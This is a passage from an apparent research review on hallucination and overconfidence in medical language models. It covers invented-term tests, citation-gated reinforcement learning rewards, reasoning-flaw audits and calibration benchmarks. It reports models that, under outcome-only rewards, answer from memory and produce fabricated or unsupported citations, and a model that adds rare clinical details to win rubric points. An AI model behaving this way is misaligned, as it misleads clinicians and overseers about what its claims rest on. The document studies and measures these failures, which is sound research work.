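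The prompts ask whether the thing exists, or assume that it does and ask about its meaning, date or place. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that don't abstain, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows rates on a sample of 1,060 terms, about half of them medical and most of the rest scientific.

| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
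| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but this depends on how they sort the models. They count only GPT-OSS and the distilled DeepSeek model as reasoning models, and not Qwen3-8B. Qwen3 models can reason at length, and Ji and colleagues class Qwen3-32B as a reasoning model. If Qwen3-8B used long reasoning in this test, then some of the lowest hallucination rates came from a reasoning model. Gemma 3 12B, which has no long reasoning stage, had the highest rates.

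Model size is another confounder. The two models that Jung and Gonen class as reasoning models have 20 and 32 billion parameters, while the six ordinary models in the comparison have 7 to 12 billion. Larger models sometimes did worse here. On questions about meaning, Llama's rate was nearly twice as high in the 70-billion-parameter version as in the 8-billion one, although the larger version is also a later release.

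PhantomBench compares each of its medical models with the general model it came from. On 1,102 invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B had an average hallucination rate of 47%, against 90% for Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral had a higher rate than Mistral 7B, at 76% against 67%. Neither result concerns reasoning, but together they add to the evidence that medical training in itself neither causes nor prevents hallucination.

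Unlike the planted-detail studies, Jung and Gonen's study also tested some of the models on real terms. The models that most often rejected invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones. Across models and question types, abstention on invented terms correlated strongly with abstention on rare real terms (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). A model may therefore treat a rare disease much like an invented one if the disease barely appeared in its training data. Jung and Gonen observed that web search often helps chatbots recognise invented terms, but some hospitals can't allow it for privacy reasons.

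A response that abstains can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 gave false information about something else, such as a related concept.

### Does longer reasoning build on the false premise?

A chain of thought could make a false premise more convincing. A model asked what "hemophilia lymphoma" means might recall that hemophilia is a bleeding disorder and lymphoma a cancer, infer that the term describes lymphoma in people with hemophilia, and then add symptoms and a treatment. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the model never checks whether the term exists. Reinforcement learning could encourage this habit, because questions with checkable answers normally have true premises, so a model gets no reward for rejecting them.

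If the extra steps themselves cause the problem, more reasoning should produce more hallucination. In Jung and Gonen's test of GPT-OSS-20B, the rate instead fell between low and medium effort. But at medium effort many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and the published rates leave these out. If the model finishes a share $c$ of its answers and a share $h$ of those hallucinate, the rate for all questions could lie anywhere between

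$$c\,h \quad\text{and}\quad c\,h + (1 - c)$$

For questions about place, the model finished only 25% of its answers and 44% of those contained hallucinations, so the full rate could be anywhere from 11% to 86%. The low-effort rate of 73% falls within that range, so we can't tell which rate is higher. The result for questions about meaning is firmer because the model finished 80% of its answers, and 41% of those contained hallucinations. Even if every unfinished answer had invented a meaning, the rate would be 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort. At high effort, the model finished so few answers that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

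The evidence against the idea that extra reasoning steps cause the harm therefore comes from one model on one type of question. That evidence fits better with the view that models have learned to answer whatever they are asked, and that extra thinking can help them detect a problem in the question. Jung and Gonen suggest another possibility, that thinking tokens help a model recall what it knows.

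The low-effort results, where almost every answer finished, also suggest that the model often fails to check whether a term exists. GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 4% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but supplied a place for 73% of them when the question assumed they did. GPT-5's improvement after a warning is consistent with this. Reasoning training can't be the only cause, because Gemma 3 12B also did much worse when the question made that assumption.

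The 4% figure may make GPT-OSS look better than it is. Jung and Gonen didn't run their test of real terms on GPT-OSS or the distilled DeepSeek model, so these models may also deny that real rare diseases exist.

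## Reinforcement learning on medical answers and fabricated citations

Almost all the comparisons so far involve finished models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. Chen and colleagues instead trained copies of one model in different ways to make MedAgent-R1, the system from the diabetes case. Rewarding only correct answers made the model about five points more accurate but nearly doubled the share of claims that no cited document supported. Adding a citation check to the reward removed most of these claims without reducing accuracy. There is less evidence on other medical reasoning models, and it is more mixed.

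### One model trained three ways

Chen and colleagues built MedAgent-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. MedAgent-R1 alternates between reasoning and searching clinical guidelines, drug labels, PubMed abstracts and a database of medical relationships. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a retrieved document, before giving its final answer.

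All three versions began with supervised fine-tuning on 38,000 worked examples, which GPT-4o planned and a larger Qwen model carried out. Chen and colleagues kept an example only if its answer was correct and the retrieved text supported its claims reasonably well on average. The supervised version had no further training. The other two went through reinforcement learning on 12,000 more questions, one with an outcome-only reward and the other with a "gated" reward that also depended on the citations. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

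In the table, accuracy is an average over four sets of medical questions. As before, the fabrication rate is the share of claims without a supporting citation. Evidence completeness measures, from 0 to 100, how well the claims match those that physicians thought a good summary should contain.

| Size | Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
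| 7B | Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| 7B | Gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| 14B | Supervised only | 73.5% | 15.2% | 66.8 |
| 14B | Outcome-only reward | 77.8% | 30.5% | 59.5 |
| 14B | Gated reward | 78.4% | 4.3% | 85.1 |

Doubling the model's size made it more accurate but barely changed the effect of the reward. However, both models are small and from the same family, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

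All three versions write out their reasoning before they answer, so the experiment separates the effect of the reward from that of reasoning. The original Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieved passages pasted into its prompt, had a fabrication rate of 17.7%, close to the supervised version's 16.5%, so learning to reason and search from examples did little harm. The rate rose with the outcome-only reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar effect outside medicine, where outcome-only training of small models made reasoning less faithful even when the answers were correct.

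### Answering from memory

Chen and colleagues think the outcome-only model learned to answer from memory and then write a justification that looks like evidence. Exam questions make this easy because a model has often learned the standard treatment in pretraining.

A reward that ignores citations could raise the fabrication rate in two ways. The model may lose the citing habits it learned in supervised fine-tuning because the reward doesn't reinforce them. Alternatively, responses that ignore the documents may be correct more often, in which case training favours them. Chen and colleagues argue that the model comes to rely on memory because this takes less effort than careful research, but a reward that depends only on the answer doesn't penalize effort. Their experiment doesn't show which of the two happened.

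They did test whether the models used the retrieved text, by replacing it with text from unrelated questions or removing it on 800 questions. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Training | Relevant documents | Unrelated documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Gated reward | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

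The outcome-only model still answered 69.4% of questions correctly when given unrelated documents, so it can't have needed the right documents for most of its answers. This supports the first half of the explanation, that the model answers from memory, but it doesn't show that the model settles on an answer before it writes the evidence.

The exact size of each drop is uncertain because the figures for relevant documents repeat the averages from the full test sets. The supervised version's unrounded score of 69.64% is impossible on 800 questions. The other two columns appear to come from the same 800 questions, and they also show a clear contrast between the models.

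The gated reward also had a drawback in this test. When the search returned the wrong documents, the gated model was 11 points less accurate than the outcome-only model. A careful doctor would notice that the documents were irrelevant and say so, but multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether a model does this.

### How the gated reward works

The total reward for a response is

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

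The accuracy term $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The factor after it, the gate, is 1 if $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns its point only when the evidence summary passes the citation check.

To compute $r_{\text{faith}}$, a separate language model estimates the probability that each cited document implies the claim. A claim's score is the highest of these probabilities, or 0 if it has no citation. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. Otherwise it is −0.5, so the model being trained can't offset an invented statistic with several well-supported claims.

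The last two terms concern the searches. The term $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return relevant text. The penalty $r_{\text{concise}}$ is $-T/8$ for $T$ searches, with a minimum of −1. It discourages the model from collecting so many documents that one of them is bound to support a claim.

The diabetes case shows how the terms combine. The outcome-only model ran one search and made three claims, two of them without a citation. Its answer was correct, but the gate closes. If its one search counts as relevant, the reward is

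$$0 + 0.2(1) + 0.5(-0.5) + 0.1(-0.125) = -0.0625$$

The gated model ran three searches on the same question. It found the trial report and correctly cited the 38% reduction as the figure for cardiovascular deaths. Suppose its three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The reward is then

$$1 + 0.2(1) + 0.5(0.90) + 0.1(-0.375) = 1.6125$$

Under an outcome-only reward, both responses would receive 1. The gated reward gives 0.6125 to a response with the same evidence but the wrong drug, which is more than it gives to the correct answer with unsupported claims. Although the gate discourages unsupported claims, an "I don't know" with equally good evidence would presumably receive 0.6125 too, so the model still has an incentive to guess when it is unsure of the answer.

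Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered:

| Version | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Without the gate or the $r_{\text{faith}}$ term | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| Without the reward for relevant searches | 73.4% | 6.5% |
| Without the penalty for extra searches | 74.9% | 5.8% |
| Without masking retrieved text in fine-tuning | 73.9% | 9.2% |

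Rewarding support without a gate cut the rate from 28.5% to 12.8%, and adding the gate removed most of the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, so at least for these questions, citations can improve without making answers less accurate. However, when Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on $r_{\text{faith}}$ from 0.5 to 1, evidence completeness rose to 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%.

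The masking result concerns the earlier fine-tuning stage. Training normally teaches a model to reproduce every word of an example, including the text its searches returned. Chen and colleagues excluded that text so the model would learn to search for facts instead of memorising them.

### Who judged the citations

GPT-5.5 judged whether each cited document contained enough evidence for the claim, and a claim passed if at least one of its documents did. The rates for the three versions were almost the same as these when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, at 17.2%, 32.5% and 5.2% respectively. The gated model had an advantage because its reward checked nearly the same property as the test, although the reward and the test used different models as judges.

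Two physicians also reviewed 300 claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of them. Most disagreements involved small inferences. For example, one document said a drug was not recommended below an eGFR of 30, and the claim said a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%, so the automated rates of unsupported claims are probably somewhat too high.

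The physicians found 29.9% of the outcome-only model's claims and 5.2% of the gated model's claims unsupported. These figures are close to GPT-5.5's overall rates, but the match is limited support for those rates. The two sets of figures should differ, because the physicians saw only claims with citations and Chen and colleagues had deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected. A blinded test gives better support, and makes the large gap between the models credible even if the exact percentages are not. Three physicians who didn't know which model had written each response rated its use of evidence, and the gated model averaged 4.32 out of 5, against 2.87 for the outcome-only model.

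### Unsupported does not mean false

As the diabetes case showed, the fabrication rate counts true claims that lack support as well as false ones. Across the models tested, 2% to 28% of claims had no citation. Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the 31.8% came from missing citations and how much from citations to the wrong document, which are more deceptive.

Many of the unsupported claims may have been true. GPT-5.5 also rated the responses for medical correctness, and the supervised version averaged 3.78 out of 5, the outcome-only version 4.38, and the gated version 4.35. Their ratings for factual support were 3.25, 2.82 and 4.55, respectively. Outcome-only training therefore appears to have made the model more correct overall but its claims harder to verify. The drop in factual support was not visible in the average of these two ratings and three others, which rose from 3.42 to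 3.65 under the outcome-only reward.

The missing support can still be harmful. Chen and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with retrieval and their own scoring rules, so the scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Outcome-only training raised the accuracy score from 56.3 to 65.8, but the safety score only from 50.5 to 51.3. The gated model scored 66.5 for accuracy and 64.5 for safety. Checking claims against guidelines may make a model more likely to find a warning or a contraindication, although the experiment doesn't establish why safety improved.

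Chen and colleagues call the failure "confident hallucination", but they didn't measure the models' confidence. Their results are about whether claims were supported and provide no evidence about calibration.

### Search-R1 and HuatuoGPT-o1

Chen and colleagues also measured fabrication in models that other groups had trained. Search-R1 learned to use a search engine through reinforcement learning on general questions, with a reward for correct answers. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B learned medical reasoning with a similar reward but did not learn to search, so its prompt included retrieved passages.

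| Model | Fabrication rate | Original model | Original model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 25.2% | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 15.8% | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 15.2% | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% |

Search-R1 fits the pattern, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the move from general to medical questions may have contributed. But HuatuoGPT-o1 had a lower fabrication rate than the model it was trained from, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always increase fabrication. HuatuoGPT-o1 may have avoided the increase because it was trained without documents and so couldn't learn to ignore them. Its medical training may also have helped, since UltraMedical, a medical model trained on preference data, improved by about as much over the same Llama model.

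HuatuoGPT-o1's training left room for false reasoning. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* describes turning 40,000 difficult exam questions into open-ended ones, each with a single reference answer. GPT-4o attempted half of these questions and also served as the verifier, comparing each answer with the reference. After a wrong answer, GPT-4o tried again with a randomly chosen strategy, such as going back to an earlier step or looking for a new approach. Once it reached the right answer, it rewrote the whole search as one smooth train of thought, with words like "hmm" and "wait".

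The developers fine-tuned Llama on about 20,000 of these examples and used the other questions for reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on medical tests rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after fine-tuning and to 63.9% after reinforcement learning. The verifier checked only the final answer at both stages, so an example with an invented mechanism or statistic could still enter the training data if it reached the right diagnosis.

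Hallucination tests of HuatuoGPT-o1 and similar models, such as m1 and MedReason, are hard to find. *DEEPMED* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on seven medical benchmarks, but measured accuracy rather than hallucination. Training rewards the paper's own model, a medical search agent, for correct answers and penalizes it for too many rounds of searching. Because this reward doesn't check citations, testing DEEPMED for fabricated citations would show whether Chen and colleagues' result extends to another system.

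*CLExEval* (2026) examines the clinical reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and GPT-4o mini on 40 rare cases. GPT-4o mini received an extra system prompt with a worked example of good reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of HuatuoGPT-o1's training.

### The same experiment without retrieval

In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical exam questions without giving it any documents. They compared a reward for correct answers and basic formatting with a "clinical" reward, which also gave the model credit for separating its analysis from its conclusion and for referring back to the analysis. They first trained some versions to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

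Two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5, counted the hallucinated claims in each response and, separately, the claims that were accurate and relevant to the case. The last column uses these two counts to estimate the share of hallucinated claims on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions.

| Training | MedQA accuracy | Hallucinated claims, MedQA | Hallucinated claims, MedMCQA | Hallucinated claims, MedXpertQA | Hallucinated share, MedQA |
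|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Outcome reward | 50.4% | 1.21 | 0.85 | 1.13 | 15% |
| Clinical reward | 52.4% | 1.06 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 10% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 51.1% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 7% |
| Imitation, then clinical reward | 53.1% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 6% |

Without the imitation stage, rewarding correct answers increased the number of hallucinated claims by about two-thirds or more on every test. The share of claims that were hallucinated also rose, so longer responses can't fully explain the increase. This result is the closest match to Chen and colleagues' result, though the judges here looked for false or unsupported medical claims instead of missing citations.

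The versions that first imitated R1 made many more accurate claims, so a smaller share of their claims on MedQA were hallucinated, but they made more hallucinated claims per response than the untrained model on all three tests. Gu and colleagues present the clinical reward as improving faithfulness, which is fair compared with the outcome reward but not compared with no training. The clinical reward checks the form of the reasoning but not its facts, which may be why it helped only modestly. Gu and colleagues don't report hallucinations after imitation alone, so readers can't tell from their table what reinforcement learning added to the versions that first imitated R1.

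No physician checked the counts, and one of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B, missed most of the false answers in MedHallu when it had to rely on memory. A judge that misses errors could still rank the versions correctly, but the counts themselves are probably unreliable.

### Longer reasoning contains more errors in total

*AnesSuite* (2025) introduces Morpheus, a group of anaesthesiology models built on Qwen2.5. Its developers fine-tuned each model on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written for anaesthesiology questions, keeping only examples with correct answers, and then used reinforcement learning. To examine the reasoning itself, they took 50 of the hardest English questions and split every response into sentences. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b picked out the sentences that contained reasoning and looked for four kinds of flaw:

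- a conclusion that doesn't follow
- a reversal of cause and effect
- an extreme conclusion from too little evidence
- a treatment that the same sentence gives a reason to avoid

| Model | Reasoning sentences | Flawed sentences | Flawed share | Flawed sentences per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 263 | 82 | 31.2% | 1.6 |
| Morpheus-7B | 1,250 | 297 | 23.8% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 330 | 76 | 23.0% | 1.5 |
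| Morpheus-14B | 1,374 | 255 | 18.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 298 | 65 | 21.8% | 1.3 |
| Morpheus-32B | 1,410 | 231 | 16.4% | 4.6 |

Each sentence became less likely to contain a flaw, but the Morpheus models wrote about four to five times as many sentences, so the total number of flaws more than tripled. The most dangerous flaw is recommending a treatment that the sentence itself argues against, and the developers cite its low rate as a sign of better safety. The share of sentences with this flaw fell at every model size. For the largest model, it fell from 2.0% to 1.0%, but the number of such sentences rose from 6 to 14.

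The relevant figure depends on how people use the output. A doctor who reads the whole chain of thought will see more mistakes, while one who reads only the answer is affected only by mistakes that carry through to it. The audit rated each sentence separately, so it can't show which mistakes carried through. If a model considered a bad treatment and rejected it in the next sentence, the first sentence could still count as flawed.

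This audit also provides little evidence about fabrication. Its prompt had gpt-oss-120b judge the logic without verifying facts, so an invented trial result would pass if the conclusion followed from it. The audit didn't include a model trained with fine-tuning alone, so it can't separate the effect of imitating R1 from that of reinforcement learning.

In *Med-U1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the length of reasoning more directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and, optionally, reasoning that matched a requested length. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on most medical tasks peaked at around 512 tokens. On MEDiQ, one of the easier tests, longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

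Zhang and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning may amplify hallucinations, but this is a hypothesis because they measured accuracy, not whether the reasoning was true. The peak in accuracy may also be specific to small models, since Warner and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on almost every medical dataset. Zhang's team tested only a limited range of reasoning lengths and notes that accuracy might recover beyond it.

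### Rewarding claims that outside sources support

A reward for detailed answers can also encourage fabrication. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes this problem in the developers' previous model, which learned from rubrics similar to HealthBench's. Once its scores on common criteria stopped improving, the model began adding rarer clinical details that could earn the remaining points, which increased the risk of hallucination.

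Baichuan-M3's reward includes a fact checker that splits each response into claims, searches guidelines and other authoritative medical sources, and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. This comes closer to testing medical truth than MedAgent-R1's check does, because the checker finds the evidence itself. A model can't pass by retrieving and citing one convenient document.

This reward roughly halved the share of refuted claims on the HealthBench-based test described earlier, which suggests that rewarding factual support also helps in a model without retrieval. But that share includes only claims that the sources contradict. An invented detail that no source mentions would probably be labeled uncertain, so the true fabrication rate could be higher.

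Checking facts during training also requires many searches, since a single training step can produce thousands of claims. The developers therefore reuse earlier verdicts for claims with the same or very similar meanings, which avoids about 85% of the searches. They acknowledge that the system can treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent, so it could accept a wrong dose because it had already verified the right one. An additional training step is meant to reduce the effect of such errors.

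## Confidence on cases built to mislead or to leave doubt

Two benchmarks from 2025 test models' confidence on cases where the usual answer is wrong or experts disagree. Models were overconfident on both, with or without reasoning training, but in different senses. They kept giving the same answer to mARC-QA questions they often got wrong, while on the script concordance test they treated weak or irrelevant findings as strong evidence.

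### Questions that punish the familiar answer

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), a different group from the MIT-led one, introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions, in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They designed the questions around what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a habit that solved earlier problems keeps a person from seeing the right solution to a new one.

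Some questions include a cue that usually points to one answer, along with a fact that rules that answer out. In one, the patient takes an anticoagulant, which in exam questions often leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. Others give a laboratory value near the usual cutoff for treatment and a reason the cutoff doesn't apply. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information. At least two of three physicians had to judge each question reasonable for a new medical graduate, which makes missing knowledge a less likely cause of errors.

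One question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 chose to recheck the pressure and claimed that special cuffs can measure it on the forehead, though no such cuffs exist. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake and repeated the false claim about cuffs in its chain of thought.

| Test taker | Reasoning model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five physicians (average) | – | 66% |
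| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 50% |
| o1 | Yes | 48% |

Most other models scored lower, and several were near or below chance. The medical models MedAlpaca and Meditron scored close to 0%, which Kim, Podlasek and colleagues attribute to off-topic reasoning. Random guessing would have done better, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the models fixate on familiar answers.

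R1 and V3 share a base model, and they differ by only two questions out of 100, too few for a test of this size to detect reliably. The prompt gave every model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, so V3 presumably wrote out its steps too. The comparison therefore tests what reasoning training adds to ordinary chain of thought, and there was no clear benefit.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to see these cases in practice. The accuracy figures therefore don't estimate how often a model would err in a clinic.

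### Confidence from 15 repeated answers

To measure confidence, the group put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs so that the prompts differed slightly but the medicine did not. They then calculated confidence from how consistent the answers were, in two ways. Let $p_k$ be the share of runs that chose option $k$, out of $K$ options. In their usual forms, the two measures are

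$$c_{\text{agreement}} = \max_k p_k, \qquad c_{\text{entropy}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Agreement is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. The entropy measure also depends on how the other answers are spread. Suppose a question has five options and a model chooses C in 12 of 15 runs. Agreement is 0.80 whatever the other three answers are. The entropy measure is 0.69 if all three are B, but 0.55 if they are A, B and D.

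R1, V3, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were all overconfident by both measures. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were more overconfident and less accurate. Newer and larger models generally had better Brier scores, but the group reports no similar trend for reasoning models.

The group also tested models on 254 clinical questions from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark closer to an ordinary exam. They write that, by comparison, mARC-QA caused "striking reductions in accuracy and Brier Score". A lower Brier score is better, so they presumably mean that the Brier score got worse.

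A worse Brier score doesn't prove that a model became more overconfident, because the score also depends on how hard the questions are. If a model has accuracy $a$ and the same confidence $c$ in every answer, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Only the first term measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The following made-up cases show how much the second term matters:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Brier score |
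|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 5 points | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 0.41 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated but has a worse Brier score than the slightly overconfident model in the first row. The group's reliability plots are better evidence of overconfidence on mARC-QA because they compare confidence with accuracy directly.

### When every sample repeats the same mistake

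Agreement between samples measures how stable an answer is, which is a good guide to accuracy only if wrong answers tend to vary. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly every time and picks the same wrong option every time on each of the others. Its agreement is 100% on every question, so its Brier score is 0.5 and its AUROC is also 0.5, no better than chance. If its answers to the questions it gets wrong were spread randomly over four options, agreement on those questions would average about 40%, and a doctor could easily see which answers to check.

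Many mARC-QA questions contain a wrong option written to mislead the model, so the benchmark is close to a worst case for this method. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues chose the method because earlier research found that it outperformed token probabilities and stated confidence on medical questions. That ranking may not hold for questions designed to produce the same error repeatedly. Models may also be less overconfident on ordinary questions, where errors probably vary more.

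The settings may also have raised agreement. The group set the temperature to zero where possible, and the small change in age may not have restored enough randomness. Answers from models that didn't allow this setting could vary more, so some of the difference in measured confidence between models may come from the settings.

Warner and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options can reveal instability that doesn't show up when the same prompt is repeated. They ran mARC-QA three times on newer models, shuffling the options in two of the runs, and then repeated the test on three models without shuffling. The table shows the difference between each model's highest and lowest accuracy.

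| Model | Options shuffled | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking off) | 5 points | 2 points |

Grok 4 looked as stable as the other models when the options were in a fixed order, but shuffling the options changed its score by 11 points. Individual answers could also have changed without affecting these total scores. The 61 models averaged 36.8% accuracy, but many were small, so the average gives little indication of whether the best models improved on R1's 52%.

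On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs and eight correctly in no more than four. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues label those eight "confidently incorrect", but R1 would have received the same label if its wrong answers had varied between runs. They argue that flawed questions would have made R1's answers vary. An ambiguous question might do that, but if the wrong answer were marked as correct, a good model would look consistently wrong. They also checked the eight questions manually and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the questions were sound.

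R1's average accuracy on these 20 questions was 51%, almost the same as on the full test. The estimate is rough with so few questions, but it suggests that the questions R1 tends to get wrong are largely different from those doctors find hard. A doctor therefore can't assume that R1 will be right because a question seems easy.

Long reasoning may itself produce consistent errors if each chain of thought explains away the decisive fact. *MedEinst* (2026), a later test of the Einstellung effect in diagnosis, examined the failures of three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B. In some failures, the chain of thought never mentioned the key evidence. In others, which the paper associates with advanced models such as GPT-5, it mentioned the evidence but included a made-up mechanism to fit it to the wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 classified the failures, including its own, and human experts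 checked a subset. Because the analysis covered only reasoning models, it can't show whether models without reasoning training make up such mechanisms less often.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) takes up the related problem of when to abstain even though medical models have reached a consensus.

### How much should a new finding count?

Medical schools have long used the script concordance test to assess judgment under uncertainty. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a finding. The test taker rates how the finding changes the case for that diagnosis or treatment, from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger), with 0 for no change.

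A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the scoring allows for their disagreement. In the usual method, a rating earns credit in proportion to the number of panelists who chose it. If $n_k$ panelists chose rating $k$, then

$$\text{credit}(k) = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

Suppose the proposed diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and the new finding is a fast heart rate. Ten experts might answer as follows:

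| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Most of the panel thinks a fast heart rate has too many causes to change the diagnosis. A model that answers +1 gets half credit, and one that answers +2 gets very little.

Liam McCoy of the University of Alberta and colleagues applied the test to language models in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they gave ten models 750 questions from ten international datasets and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The table also includes two models from the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

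| Model | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The preprint calls it surprising that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, since o1-preview usually does better on medical benchmarks. The published study added o3, which beat both, so reasoning models came first and last in this table.

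### Treating irrelevant findings as evidence

The ratings show overconfidence more clearly than the total scores do. Models chose extreme ratings too often, and PcMED Project reports that reasoning models in particular overused strong, definitive answers. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained a finding that should not have changed the diagnosis. The models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time. McCoy told The Gateway that the more powerful reasoning models were especially bad at handling such findings. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some recent changes meant to improve reasoning made the overconfidence worse.

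None of these accounts gives the rate of extreme ratings for each model, so how much reasoning models differ from the others is unclear. However, a model's ability to ignore irrelevant findings could greatly affect its total score. A model that misjudged 90% of these findings would lose credit on 27% of the test, although partial credit would reduce the loss.

PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step might make it less flexible when a case is uncertain. The reported pattern of ratings fits this idea, but o3 ranked first, which is evidence against it as a general rule. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

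Overreacting to findings can produce poor calibration, as Bayes' rule shows. A finding multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

An irrelevant finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability of a diagnosis. Suppose a diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right, and a model treats an irrelevant finding as if its ratio were 5. The model's odds rise from 0.43 to 2.14, which raises its probability to 68%. A second identical mistake raises it to 91%, although the true probability is still 30%.

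The test doesn't measure calibration directly, because a rating of +2 has no fixed probability attached to it. A model might choose +2 where a doctor who made the same judgment would choose +1. The test also compares ratings with expert opinion, without checking which patients turned out to have the disease, so researchers can't calculate an ECE or a Brier score from it. The choice of experts can matter too. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020) examined the role of the experts' experience in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*.

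### The same idea with emergency patients

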